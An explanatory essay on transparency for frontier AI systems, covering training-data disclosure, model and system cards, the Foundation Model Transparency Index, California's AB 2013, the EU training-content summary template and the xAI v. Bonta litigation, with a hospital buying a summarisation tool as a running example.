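# What transparency means for frontier AI systems: disclosing training data and demonstrating that a system works

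## What can "transparency" mean for an AI system?

Transparency means that the company behind an AI system lets outsiders learn what material went into it, how the company tested it, or how it behaves. Most of the demand concerns frontier AI systems, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. These are products built on the most capable general-purpose models of their time, together with their tools, instructions and safeguards. Laws in the European Union and California require developers to disclose, or publish, some information about their models or their own practices, and companies publish other information voluntarily. People who call for more transparency often want different things, so a company can fully satisfy one group without giving another anything it wants.

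Suppose a hospital wants software that condenses a patient's notes into one page for a doctor to read before a consultation. Several developers' models could do the job. The hospital needs to know which is least likely to leave out a penicillin allergy, and it has to learn this from what the developers publish or find out for itself.

### How developers make a model, and what they could disclose

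The core of such a product is a large language model, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called parameters. Developers set these numbers in stages. In pre-training, the model receives huge quantities of text and predicts each next token (a word or a piece of one). After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the model assign a higher probability to the tokens that actually came next. After pre-training, the model can continue a document plausibly but makes a poor assistant.

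In post-training, the next stage, the developer trains the model further on sample answers and on people's judgements of which of two answers is better. The developer also uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the score of each attempt is used to adjust it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 mentions crowd workers, hired through outside platforms, who choose between answers and try to provoke bad ones. Gains in ability increasingly come from post-training, according to *AI Safety Report 2026*, a heise online news article about the international scientific report of the same name.

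Then someone builds a product around the model, adding standing instructions that the user never sees, tools such as a search function or a connection to a records database, and filters that block some requests and answers. The hospital may well buy this product from a medical-software vendor that rents the model from a developer.

A developer can disclose information about each stage. For pre-training, it can publish where the text came from, under what licences, and what it filtered out. For post-training, it can publish who rated the answers and which other models supplied examples. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026), for instance, names the earlier GPT-5.4 as a source of machine-generated material. The material from both stages counts as training data, which covers everything a developer uses to set the parameters. For later stages, the developer can publish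 test results, the product's instructions and safeguards, and records of what went wrong in use.

People who call for transparency mainly want to know about one of four things: the training data, the developer's safety practices (such as which dangers it tests for and what it does when a test goes badly), the test results, or the reasons for a single output, such as why the software wrote a particular word in a patient's summary. A separate research field, interpretability, tries to explain single outputs, and disputes over what frontier developers should publish are mostly about the other three.

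Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) divide transparency differently in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which the state's governor requested. They list cybersecurity and the effects of a model after release as separate areas. They usually favour disclosure to the public, because journalists, academics and citizens are often the first to notice harm, but they accept that some material should go only to a government agency or a certified auditor.

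### Describing, giving access, demonstrating

A developer can be open about any of these objects to very different degrees. For training data, *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes describing the data from giving access to it. A description may cover the dataset itself (size, sources, cleaning, whether it contains personal or copyrighted material) or its supply chain (who collected it, with whose consent, and what the people who labelled it earned). Access has three levels. A membership query shows only whether a given document was in the training data. Partial access covers samples or some of the component datasets, and full access covers all the data.

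Descriptions vary widely in quality. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026) applies a three-point scale to AI vendors' answers to public-sector buyers. One of the lowest-scoring answers, from a seller of object-detection software, gave buyers no useful information. The company wrote that its staff had curated the data legally, by proprietary methods, and to a standard above industry best practice.

Even a detailed description is hard to check from outside. As Shen and colleagues explain, a model can have memorised a text without ever reproducing it, so a failure to extract the text proves little. Questioning a model also cannot reveal whether the people in its data gave consent. If a developer hands over a dataset, researchers can test whether the developer used it by checking whether the model assigns its text a higher probability than comparable text from elsewhere. They would find it much harder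 to establish whether the developer left something out, because they would have to know what to look for.

Transparency can also mean demonstration, which is giving outsiders enough evidence to conclude that a system does what its developer claims under stated conditions. Access can make a demonstration possible, but it is not itself a demonstration. For example, a hospital with a full copy of a model's training text would still not know how well the model summarises. Some demonstrations require access only to the working product, not to the training data.

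| | Description | Access | Demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | A list of sources and sizes | Membership queries, samples or the full dataset | Evidence that the list is accurate and complete |
| Safety practices | A published policy | Internal records open to a reviewer | Evidence that the developer followed the policy and that it reduced the risk |
| Test results | A score in a published document | The test questions, the answers, or the model itself | A result that others can reproduce and that bears on the intended use |

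Most of what is called transparency falls in the table's first column. Bommasani and colleagues, who summarize their approach as "trust but verify", describe transparency as a means to accountability that is often not enough without separate verification.

### From datasheets to system cards

The practice of describing AI systems in standard documents goes back to two proposals from 2018. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) borrows its idea from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet listing its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. It proposes a similar sheet for datasets, with questions about why the dataset was made, what it contains, how it was collected and cleaned, and what it should be used for. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) counts more than fifty of these questions and describes two contemporary alternatives: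 data statements, which record the language varieties and speakers behind a text collection, and dataset nutrition labels, which report statistics.

The electronics analogy is weak because a capacitor's datasheet reports how the capacitor performed on a test bench, whereas a dataset does nothing until someone trains a model on it. Gebru and colleagues observed that even electronic components end up in systems that may behave very differently from the components themselves, and they wrote that a datasheet is not meant to verify or prove a dataset's composition. They wanted people to fill in the sheets by hand, because part of the purpose was to make a dataset's creators think.

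The companion proposal, *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), asked developers to release each trained model with a one- or two-page record of its intended uses, the uses to avoid, and its measured performance, broken down by groups such as age and skin type and by combinations of them. Its worked examples were one model that detects smiling faces and another that detects toxic comments. The template has a section for training data, but warns that this "may not be possible to provide in practice". So documenting data and documenting performance were separate from the start, and Timnit Gebru co-wrote both papers. *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025) reports that each paper has more than 2,000 citations and that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, adopted model cards.

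Frontier developers now publish system cards, a much longer form of model card that reports a model's tests, limits and safeguards at release. The system card for Claude Opus 5 is 194 pages long.

### One word, two demands

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published an open letter asking for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. Gebru, Bender and two colleagues, who had co-written "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper critical of large language models, replied three days later in the *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (2023). They called for "regulation that enforces transparency", meaning that people should always know when they are looking at synthetic media, and that the law should make developers document and disclose their training data and model architectures. They were concerned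 about the taking of artists' and writers' work, the exploitation of workers, the flood of synthetic media and the concentration of power. The training data is an obvious place to look for at least the first two of these harms.

Hugging Face's *Policy Questions Blog 1*, a statement prepared for a panel of the US National AI Advisory Committee, makes a broader case for disclosing training data. It describes AI systems as "first and foremost a representation of their development datasets" and proposes, as a minimum standard, a list of the datasets with their sizes and purposes, and an account of where the data came from and on what conditions.

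Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) uses "transparency" to mean public disclosure of safety practices. It proposes requiring the largest developers to publish a safety framework that explains how they will assess and reduce severe risks. The framework would have to cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harms, as well as harm from models acting autonomously against their makers' intentions. Developers would certify their own compliance, and lying about it would be illegal. They would also publish a system card with each release. Anthropic's example thresholds for deciding which developers to cover are annual revenue of about $100 million or annual research or capital spending of about $1 billion. The proposal would not require developers to disclose training data.

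A developer could meet Anthropic's proposal in full without telling an illustrator whether her work was in the dataset. Publishing every source and labelling contract, in turn, would not tell a government whether the developer had tested the model for help with biological weapons. System cards show how little the two kinds of disclosure overlap. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is very long, but its section on data and training describes the data in one sentence, as "diverse datasets" filtered partly to reduce personal information.

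Each demand reflects the concerns of the people who made it. Anthropic's also matches its existing practice, since the company already had a safety framework and wrote that the required one would be "akin to" it. Which kind of disclosure the rules should prioritize is a separate question, and the hospital more immediately needs to know what it can do with the documents that now exist.

### What the hospital can learn

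EU law requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. OpenAI's summary for GPT-5.5 reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text, the largest of the three size ranges on the form. The sources include Common Crawl (a public archive of web pages), the company's own web crawling, users' conversations, synthetic data, and private datasets from partners "spanning a diverse set of domains and contexts". Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gives the same size range and similar sources, plus text from physical documents the company acquired. Neither summary mentions clinical notes, so a hospital cannot tell whether either model trained on discharge letters, or on how many.

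A hospital can still learn some useful things from these disclosures. Both companies may train on some users' conversations, depending on settings and terms, which is a good reason to forbid staff from pasting notes into personal accounts. A hospital that keeps records in Basque will find the language named in Anthropic's summary, but no indication of how well the model handles it.

The system cards come closer to answering the hospital's question. Both companies report scores on HealthBench Professional, a benchmark of 525 physician-written conversations covering consultations, documentation and research. Another language model grades the answers against a list of criteria. Longer answers tend to score higher, so the companies also report scores adjusted for length. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports a score of 57.2 before adjustment and 51.8 after. Anthropic reports 73.4 and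 59.8 for Claude Opus 5.

Opus 5 looks better on both counts, but it lost 13.6 points to the adjustment for length. OpenAI deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. If Anthropic applied the same rate, Opus 5's answers averaged about 6,600 characters, against some 3,800 for GPT-5.5. That length is a drawback in a tool meant to shorten text, although an instruction to be brief might fix it. The gap between the two scores is only a rough guide, because each company tested its own model and Anthropic used an older Claude as the grader.

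Other figures in the cards need similar care. OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 on conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. It found that the model's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than its predecessor's, but its responses contained an error only 3% less often because it made more claims per response. A doctor reads the whole summary, so the 3% figure is the relevant one, and even that comes from chatbot conversations, not summaries of patient files. Published scores can also be wrong. OpenAI revised GPT-6 Astra's HealthBench values 19 days after release because it had misconfigured the test. Reading a 194-page card takes patience and expertise. *Building trust in AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, reports that Anthropic found standard model cards often fail to get key information across to non-specialists.

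No developer's document covers this hospital's notes, with their abbreviations and copied-forward entries, or the vendor's product around the model, so the hospital has to run its own trial. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* offers a workable design. The researchers drew 100 emergency visits at random and had two models summarise each one. Reviewers then compared the summaries with the original notes and sorted the errors into inaccuracies, inventions and clinically relevant omissions. The models were GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, so the error counts are long out of date, but the method can be used with any model.

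A trial can also reveal problems that nobody thought to put in a benchmark. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians gave 147 sets of comments on summaries from a tool already built into their records system. Most of the feedback was positive. The inaccuracies they reported more often involved missing or confusing information than invented information. One summary listed a patient's aortic stenosis, a narrowing of a heart valve, as "severe" where the notes had "moderate", an error that could lead a doctor to choose the wrong treatment. Free-text comments from ten people can show what kinds of error occur but not how often, and they probably understate omissions, since a doctor has to know the chart to notice a gap. Checking a random sample of summaries against the full notes, as in the emergency study, addresses both problems.

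If the hospital does this well, it has a full demonstration, but only for one version of one product on one department's notes. The result no longer applies when the vendor switches to a new model or the hospital extends the tool to another ward. *Evaluating AI Generated Summaries for Cancer Patients* (2026) notes that hospitals have little guidance on monitoring such tools once they are in use for changes in the model's behaviour, changes in the notes, or worse results in some groups of patients.

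## What do developers disclose about their training data, and what must they disclose?

Vague descriptions of training data, like the ones the hospital found, are normal in the industry. The best evidence is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford, Princeton, MIT and elsewhere have published three times since October 2023. ("Foundation model" is another name for a general-purpose model.) The index has 100 indicators of what a company has made public, and a company earns a point for each one it satisfies.

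In the 2025 edition, 20 of the indicators concern training data. A company earns points for naming its five largest sources of licensed data and giving details of what it paid for them. It also earns points for naming its web crawler (the program that collects pages) and explaining how a website can refuse it. Other points are for stating where its data labourers live and how it pays them. The other 80 indicators cover topics such as the water used in training, monthly user numbers and protection for whistleblowers. The researchers ask each company to report on its own practices. If a major company declines, they can compile a report themselves from public documents.

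*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave companies an average score of 40 out of 100, down from 58 in May 2024 and just above the 37 of October 2023. IBM scored 95, the highest result in any edition, while xAI (the maker of the chatbot Grok) and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14 each. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba scored in between, averaging 36. Five of those seven belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and all five ranked in the exact middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that big companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but have little to gain from a high one.

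Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that companies are most secretive about their training data, the computing power used for training, and how their models are used and with what effects. Companies that release a model's parameters for anyone to download are not necessarily open about its data. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all release parameters, and they averaged 30 out of 100 on the index. The type of customer seems to matter more. The four companies that sell mainly to other businesses earned around five times as many points as the rest on data, computing power and the other ingredients of a model, perhaps because corporate buyers ask for documentation before they sign.

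The fall in the average score from 58 to 40 probably overstates how much less transparent companies became. The researchers rewrote the indicators for 2025 and made several harder to satisfy, so a company that published the same documents in both years could lose points. They also added DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney, none of which scored above 32. Without those four, the 2025 average would be about 49. The share of contacted companies that submitted reports also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, and companies that write their own reports score considerably higher. The rise in 2024 should be discounted too, because that was the first year in which companies could use their reports to publish new information, and they did so for 16.6 indicators on average.

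However, some of the decline is real. Under the same new rules, Meta's score fell by 29 points, while Amazon's fell by 2 and Google's by 6. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. Mistral's 37-point drop is harder to interpret, because Mistral wrote its own report in 2024 and left the next one to the researchers.

A company can earn a point on the index by publishing an answer, even if the answer is false. The researchers score reports and public documents and do not inspect the datasets, so a company that listed five invented sources of licensed data could earn the same point as one that listed five real ones. The December 2025 edition also came too early to count most of the documents that companies have since published under two new laws. Wan and colleagues did not expect market forces to improve disclosure on many of the most opaque subjects, so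 those laws are the main hope for learning more.

### California: twelve topics, no set level of detail

California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013) took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers of generative AI systems to post documentation about their training data on their own websites before they make a system available to Californians, and again before they release a substantial modification. The requirement applies whether or not users pay, and it covers systems released since January 2022 (Public.Law, *Civil Code section 3111*).

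The documentation must include a "high-level summary" of the datasets. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), a legal blog post that reprints much of a court order, lists the twelve topics it has to cover:

1. the sources or owners of the datasets
2. how the datasets further the system's purpose
3. the number of data points, for which general ranges will do
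4. the types of data points
5. whether copyright, trademark or patent protects any of the data
6. whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets
7. whether they include personal information
8. whether they include aggregate consumer information
9. whether and why the developer cleaned or modified them
10. when the developer collected the data, and whether it is still collecting
11. when it first used the datasets
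12. whether it used synthetic data

A developer can answer several of these in one word. The law has no minimum company size, and it exempts only certain systems for security, aircraft operation and national defence. The law firm Goodwin (2026) warns that the law may cover companies that materially modify someone else's model. The hospital's software vendor might therefore have to provide its own summary if it retrains a rented model on patient notes.

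AB 2013 contains no penalties. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, expects California's attorney general to enforce it, if at all, through the state's general unfair competition law. He also notes that the statute doesn't specify how detailed the required high-level summary must be. As of January 2026, the attorney general had issued no guidance on this.

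The leading companies have disclosed very little in response to California's law. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* is under 300 words long and covers all the company's systems at once. It lists the sources as publicly available data, data from partners, data from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. It gives the size as "trillions of tokens". Some of the data "may be protected by copyright" and some "may include personal information". OpenAI started collecting data around 2018 and first used the datasets in 2021. Apart from these dates, the summary is so general that almost any rival could post the same text. OpenAI names no dataset or owner, although sources or owners are the first topic on the law's list, and does not say whether it bought or licensed any data.

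xAI's statement also sorts the data into broad groups, such as public internet data and third-party material, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*. Sokhansanj judges Anthropic's to be general as well, though less so than OpenAI's. Johnston, in *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?*, argues from its formatting that a chatbot wrote Anthropic's statement, and takes this as a sign that the company and its peers do not take the law seriously. Formatting is weak evidence of authorship, and a text that Claude drafted could still be accurate.

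Goodwin reports that many smaller developers were waiting to see the large developers' first statements and will probably base their own summaries on them. Unless the attorney general objects, OpenAI's few paragraphs could become the working definition of "high-level".

### The European Union: a form to fill in

The EU's AI Act imposes a similar duty but prescribes a format. Providers of general-purpose models must publish "a sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content, using a template that the European Commission issued on 24 July 2025. The six-page template has three parts. The first covers the provider, the model, and the types of training data (text, images, audio, video), with a choice of three size ranges for each type. The second lists the data's sources, divided into public datasets, private datasets, material crawled from the web, user data, synthetic data and other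 sources. The third covers what the provider did to respect copyright holders' opt-outs and to remove illegal content.

The most demanding field is in the second part. The law firm Pinsent Masons explains that providers who crawl the web must list the sites they took the most data from. *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025), an opinion piece by two staff members of the digital-policy organisation Open Future, puts the threshold at the top 10% of domain names by volume of content.

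| | California's AB 2013 | EU public summary |
|---|---|---|
| Who must publish | Developers of generative AI systems available to Californians | Providers of general-purpose models on the EU market |
| Format | Free text on twelve topics | A form in three parts |
| Size of the data | Number of data points; ranges allowed | One of three ranges for each kind of data |
| Websites crawled | No separate topic | The most heavily crawled domain names |
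| Older releases | Anything since January 2022, due by January 2026 | Models on the market before August 2025, due by August 2027 |
| Enforcement | Probably the attorney general, under unfair-competition law | The EU AI Office, since August 2026 |

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) presents the form as a "common minimal baseline". Open Future had proposed a stricter form and complains that the ranges are too broad. The top range for text, for instance, starts at 10 trillion tokens and has no upper limit, so one model in that range could have been trained on several times as much text as another. A form still has one large advantage over a list of topics, because anyone can see when a field is empty or an answer does not match the question.

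### Who has published a summary, and how good it is

The duty applied to new models from 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce it until a year later. For most of that year, the leading developers did not fill in the form. OpenAI released GPT-5 five days after the duty began, Google released Gemini 3 in November, and Mistral released its 3-series models around the start of December. Each company instead published a short passage about training data in the model's documentation. Google's passage lists public datasets, crawled data, licensed data, user data, data from its own business operations and workforce, and synthetic data, but names no specific datasets. All three companies had committed to publishing the summary by signing the EU's voluntary code of practice.

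Open Future suggests that companies may have delayed because each was waiting for another to go first. They may also have been reluctant to admit that they all train on much the same data, which is everything publicly available they can get. If so, completed forms would show nearly identical lists of websites and reveal no real secrets.

In January 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz searched for completed forms (*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, 2026). They looked first for summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI and found none. They found four from smaller developers, and a Microsoft file for its Phi-4 model that resembled the form but did not have its title.

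They graded these five documents by breaking the form into 242 small checks, which they call metrics, such as whether the provider's name is present. An evaluator scored each check 1, 0.5 or 0, and a second person verified the scores. Important fields, such as the details of data sources, carried more weight. The weighted scores produce one grade for transparency (whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct) and one for usefulness (whether people can find and understand it well enough to act on it).

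| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | B+ | A |
| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | B+ | B+ |
| Bielik v3 | SpeakLeash | B+ | C+ |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | D | F |

Apertus did best because its makers completed every field and marked the ones that did not apply. Bielik, a Polish-language model built on one of Mistral's, lost marks because its summary refers readers to separate papers for its public data sources. Microsoft left whole sections out of its file and answered the form's question about training on public data with "Microsoft follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". Microsoft's low grades may be a little unfair, since the company never said the file was meant to satisfy the AI Act.

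The grades measure how well a developer completed the form, not how much a reader learns about the data. Bria AI says that it trains only on licensed material, so most of the sections on sources did not apply to it, and it scored 100% for transparency on all of them. The evaluators also relied only on the documents, so a false but thorough summary could have scored well.

A later article, *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort et al., 2026), argues that if small teams can complete the form, rich companies can too. They can, but the obstacle was probably always legal risk rather than effort. A developer that uses open or licensed data risks little by listing it. Anthropic, by contrast, agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle *Bartz v. Anthropic*, one of many copyright lawsuits over training data.

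Developers responded more to the approaching enforcement date than to the duty itself. In mid-2026, Maynard, writing on a personal website, still found only the usual paragraph of prose from Anthropic, Mistral and xAI. OpenAI's summary for GPT-5.5 is dated 29 July 2026, and its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July, three days before enforcement began. Anthropic has since published summaries for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 5.5, and Mistral has published one too. On the enforcement date, the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, where two of the grading study's three authors work, gave its tally in the title of a post, *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*.

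Several well-known companies have received low grades for their summaries. In the running table of grades in AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, DeepSeek-V4's summary has a D+ on both scales, Midjourney's has a D and a D+, and Phi-4's still has a D and an F. The lab had not yet graded Claude Opus 5.5.

The fullest recent example from a leading developer is OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), completed the day before the company released the model in the EU. It discloses much that the California statement leaves out. OpenAI ticked the top size range for all four kinds of data: more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than a billion images, and more than a million hours each of audio and video. It collected some of the data as late as 6 August 2026, less than a month before release. OpenAI says it designed its crawler, GPTBot, to respect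 robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner states what crawlers may collect. Three earlier OpenAI models and unnamed specialised models, some of them from other companies, generated synthetic data for the new model. OpenAI also hired experienced professionals to create examples of office work.

But OpenAI avoided the questions that matter most to rights holders. Asked whether it has commercial licensing agreements with them, it ticked "Other" rather than "Yes" or "No", and explained that it enters into "broad partnerships" that may include access to content. The only public dataset it named is Common Crawl, the web archive that also appears in its summary for GPT-5.5. In the field for the most relevant domain names, it listed kinds of site, such as patent repositories, government resources and "document-hosting and sharing services". A novelist can't tell from this list whether OpenAI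 crawled a particular file-sharing site.

On the enforcement date, the AI Accountability Lab found that no provider, including OpenAI, had named the specific websites it crawled, even though the form explicitly calls for domains. Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' comments, and the lab found nothing in Anthropic's summary about which domains the company had scraped. Mistral did not name its crawler, and website owners need that name to block it. Without the lists of domains, nobody can yet test Open Future's guess that they would all look alike.

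OpenAI's two documents also give start dates for data collection that seem inconsistent. In the California document, OpenAI says it began collecting data around 2018. In the EU summary, it says the collection period for crawled data starts in "approximately March 2013", more than two years before OpenAI existed. The difference may be innocent. For example, the earlier date could come from old pages in an archive that somebody else compiled. But neither document explains it, and an outsider cannot tell which date is right, or whether both are.

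### xAI v. Bonta

A US appeals court is now considering how much disclosure California can require. On 29 December 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect, xAI sued the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, in federal court. The next day it posted a short summary of its training data, which it said revealed no trade secrets. It argued that full compliance would require it to disclose more, and asked the court for a preliminary injunction, which would stop California from enforcing the law against it while the case continued.

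Judge Jesus Bernal refused xAI's request on 4 March 2026. He first rejected California's argument that xAI had no right to sue because it faced no real threat of enforcement. According to PPC Land (2026), a marketing-industry news site, he reasoned that xAI had complied only in part, plainly wished to disclose no more, and had received no promise from the state not to enforce the law against it. He then found that xAI had not shown that it was likely to win on any of its three claims.

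The first claim concerns trade secrets. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government from taking private property without compensation, and since 1984 the Supreme Court has accepted that a trade secret can be property. A trade secret is information that a company has kept secret and that is valuable because it is secret. xAI says that its skill lies in choosing datasets and deciding how to use them, and that publishing that knowledge would destroy its value.

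Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, separates two versions of xAI's takings argument. In the bolder version, the law appropriates xAI's property. Hattingh knows of no case in which that theory has succeeded for a trade secret. In the more conventional version, the law regulates the property so heavily that it amounts to a taking. A court would then weigh the economic damage, the public purpose of the rule, and whether xAI could reasonably have expected to keep the information secret when it invested in it. The law's reach back to 2022 helps xAI, because a company cannot withdraw from a market it has already been in. The lack of an exemption for trade secrets also helps. But Hattingh argues that nobody investing in such a new industry could have counted on it staying unregulated.

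Both versions hold only if a high-level summary would reveal a real secret, and Hattingh doubts that it would. A company that had invented a better way of filtering data could say that it filters its data without describing the method. Bernal's objection was similar but narrower. He accepted that a dataset could in principle be a trade secret, but xAI had written about the industry in general terms and had conceded that many companies' datasets overlap. It had not alleged that its own datasets were unique, unusually large or cleaned in a distinctive way. According to Popular AI, xAI has argued on appeal that competitors who learned only some of its sources could get useful hints about which data to gather.

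The free-speech claim came closer to succeeding. The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it, and the outcome often depends on which test a court applies. xAI wanted strict scrutiny, which requires the state to show that the law is closely tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws survive it. Courts give commercial speech less protection, and they can give less still when a rule requires companies to publish uncontroversial facts about their products.

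Bernal agreed that a law forcing a company to communicate directly with the public would normally face strict scrutiny, but he held that AB 2013 probably concerns commercial speech, because it gives people information they can use to choose between products. He therefore applied an intermediate test, which requires the law to directly advance a substantial government interest and be no more extensive than necessary. xAI had also argued that the state's real aim was to influence what Grok says by exposing "biased" data. Bernal found nothing in the statute to support this, and the language xAI relied on came from a labour federation that had supported the bill.

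As an example of an unpolitical use for the information, he described a buyer who wants to know whether a developer trained a model on certain medical data, and so whether it is likely to be reliable for the buyer's purposes. The hospital is in nearly the same position. He wrote that it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could learn anything useful from information about the datasets. He may be right about the information that the law could require, but OpenAI's statement would not help such a buyer, because it mentions medical research only as something OpenAI's systems advance.

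The first statements under the law could therefore help either California or xAI. Sokhansanj notes that if California accepts statements as general as OpenAI's, xAI will have to explain why a similar one would expose valuable secrets when its competitors published theirs without apparent difficulty. But the more general the statements California accepts, the harder it will be for the state to show that they help anyone choose a product. Bernal allowed for that argument, writing that further litigation might demonstrate "the limited utility of high-level dataset summaries". He also saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win on free speech, but an injunction required a likelihood of success.

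xAI's third claim was that the law is too vague to obey. The statute does not define "dataset" or "data point", and its list of topics is open-ended, so a company that covers all twelve cannot be sure that it has done enough. Bernal answered that xAI had used the word "dataset" throughout its own complaint without difficulty, and that an incomplete list still gives more guidance than none, which the law sometimes permits. xAI had also asked whether it must describe systems that it licenses from others. Since it had not claimed to have any, he declined to decide. He left for later the puzzle of why the statute refers in one place to data used to "train" a system and in another to data used in its "development".

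xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. In its opening brief, as described in MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026), it fastened on Bernal's remark that "consumer curiosity" is generally not a good enough reason to compel speech. By its account, that was the only interest California had put forward, and the judge had merely speculated that the state might find a better one later. California replied in July that information to help people choose between products is "classic commercial speech", according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, which usually argues for limits on what governments can do about speech, took California's side. Its brief, which it describes on the page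 Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), urges a relaxed test for laws that make companies give accurate information about their products.

The court heard oral argument on 18 November 2026. Popular AI reports that Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end, a fair question because the statute's list is open-ended. As of 28 November the court had not ruled. Bernal has paused the case in his court in the meantime, and the duty to publish remains in force for xAI and other developers. The appeal concerns only the injunction, so even a defeat for xAI would leave its constitutional claims undecided.

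The ruling could still have effects well beyond training data. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear for disclosure laws across the country, including future ones. Sokhansanj thinks a court that accepted xAI's free-speech arguments would call into question two state laws on the safety practices of frontier developers, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, along with disclosure rules in finance, health and environmental protection. Hattingh considers the two safety laws better protected against the trade-secret claim, because they exempt trade secrets and aim to prevent catastrophes. The exemption would help less against the free-speech claim, since a company can object to compelled speech even when the facts it must publish aren't secret.

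## What can disclosing training data achieve, and for whom?

The dispute between xAI and California is partly about whether information about training data is useful to anyone. That depends on who wants it, because a person worried about her privacy, a novelist, a buyer worried about bias and a worker who labels data need different facts. Shen and colleagues worked out the minimum a developer would have to disclose to satisfy each of them. Their levels of disclosure range from descriptions of the data and its supply chain, through membership queries and samples, to the full dataset.

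| Who is asking | What they need to know | Least disclosure that would answer | What the two laws provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| A consumer who avoids products built on personal data | Whether the data includes any | Description of the dataset | A general statement |
| A person who may be in the data | Whether the developer used her posts or her name | Membership query | Nothing about individuals |
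| A novelist | Whether the developer used her book | Membership query | Nothing about individual works |
| A publisher that sells licences | Whether the developer had a licence | Supply-chain information | Whether the developer licensed any data at all |
| An auditor looking for bias | Whether the data represents a given population | A large random sample or the full dataset | For the public, types of source and broad size ranges; for regulators and approved assessors of some high-risk systems in the EU, the data itself |
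| A buyer who cares about working conditions | Who labelled the data and for what pay | Supply-chain information | Nothing |

The law gives the consumer in the first row the right kind of disclosure, but she can do little with it. In its AB 2013 disclosure, OpenAI says that some of its data "may include personal information". The leading developers all train on as much of the web as they can get, so the same is probably true of every competing product. Someone who wants to know whether a developer used her old forum posts about an illness needs a membership query, and in January 2026 Shen and colleagues knew of no policy that would give her one. A query service would also need limits, because if it accepted names or keywords as well as whole documents, her employer could use it to find the posts.

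The novelist learns just as little from OpenAI's statement that some of its data "may be protected by copyright". Text is copyrighted from the moment someone writes it, so almost any large collection from the web contains copyrighted text. The EU's list of heavily crawled domains would have narrowed her search if developers had filled it in. Even confirmation that her work was used might not get her any money. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) notes that the first two US rulings on the question held that training a language model can be fair use, a lawful use without permission, though with significant limits. Some lawsuits also concern how developers acquired their copies, because some took books from pirate libraries. For those cases, she would also need supply-chain information.

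A buyer worried about bias can learn something from ordinary descriptions of the data, such as where the text came from and how the developer filtered it. Checking whether the data represents a particular group of patients requires at least a large random sample. The EU's AI Act requires the data behind high-risk systems, including some medical ones, to be "sufficiently representative". The Act lets regulators and some approved outside assessors examine that data when necessary, but gives buyers and independent researchers no such right. Shen and colleagues add that representative data is neither necessary nor sufficient for an unbiased model, because a developer can give some examples more weight than others during training.

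Neither law helps data workers, because neither AB 2013's twelve topics nor the EU's form covers who labelled the data or what they earned. Shen and colleagues cite investigative reporting on Kenyan annotators who did traumatising work without job security. They point to a precedent, a 2010 California law that requires retailers and manufacturers to disclose their standards on slavery and trafficking in their supply chains. A similar rule for AI might be easier to police than most rules on data disclosure. Testing a model can't reveal what its annotators earned, but any annotator whose contract allowed it could contradict a false figure.

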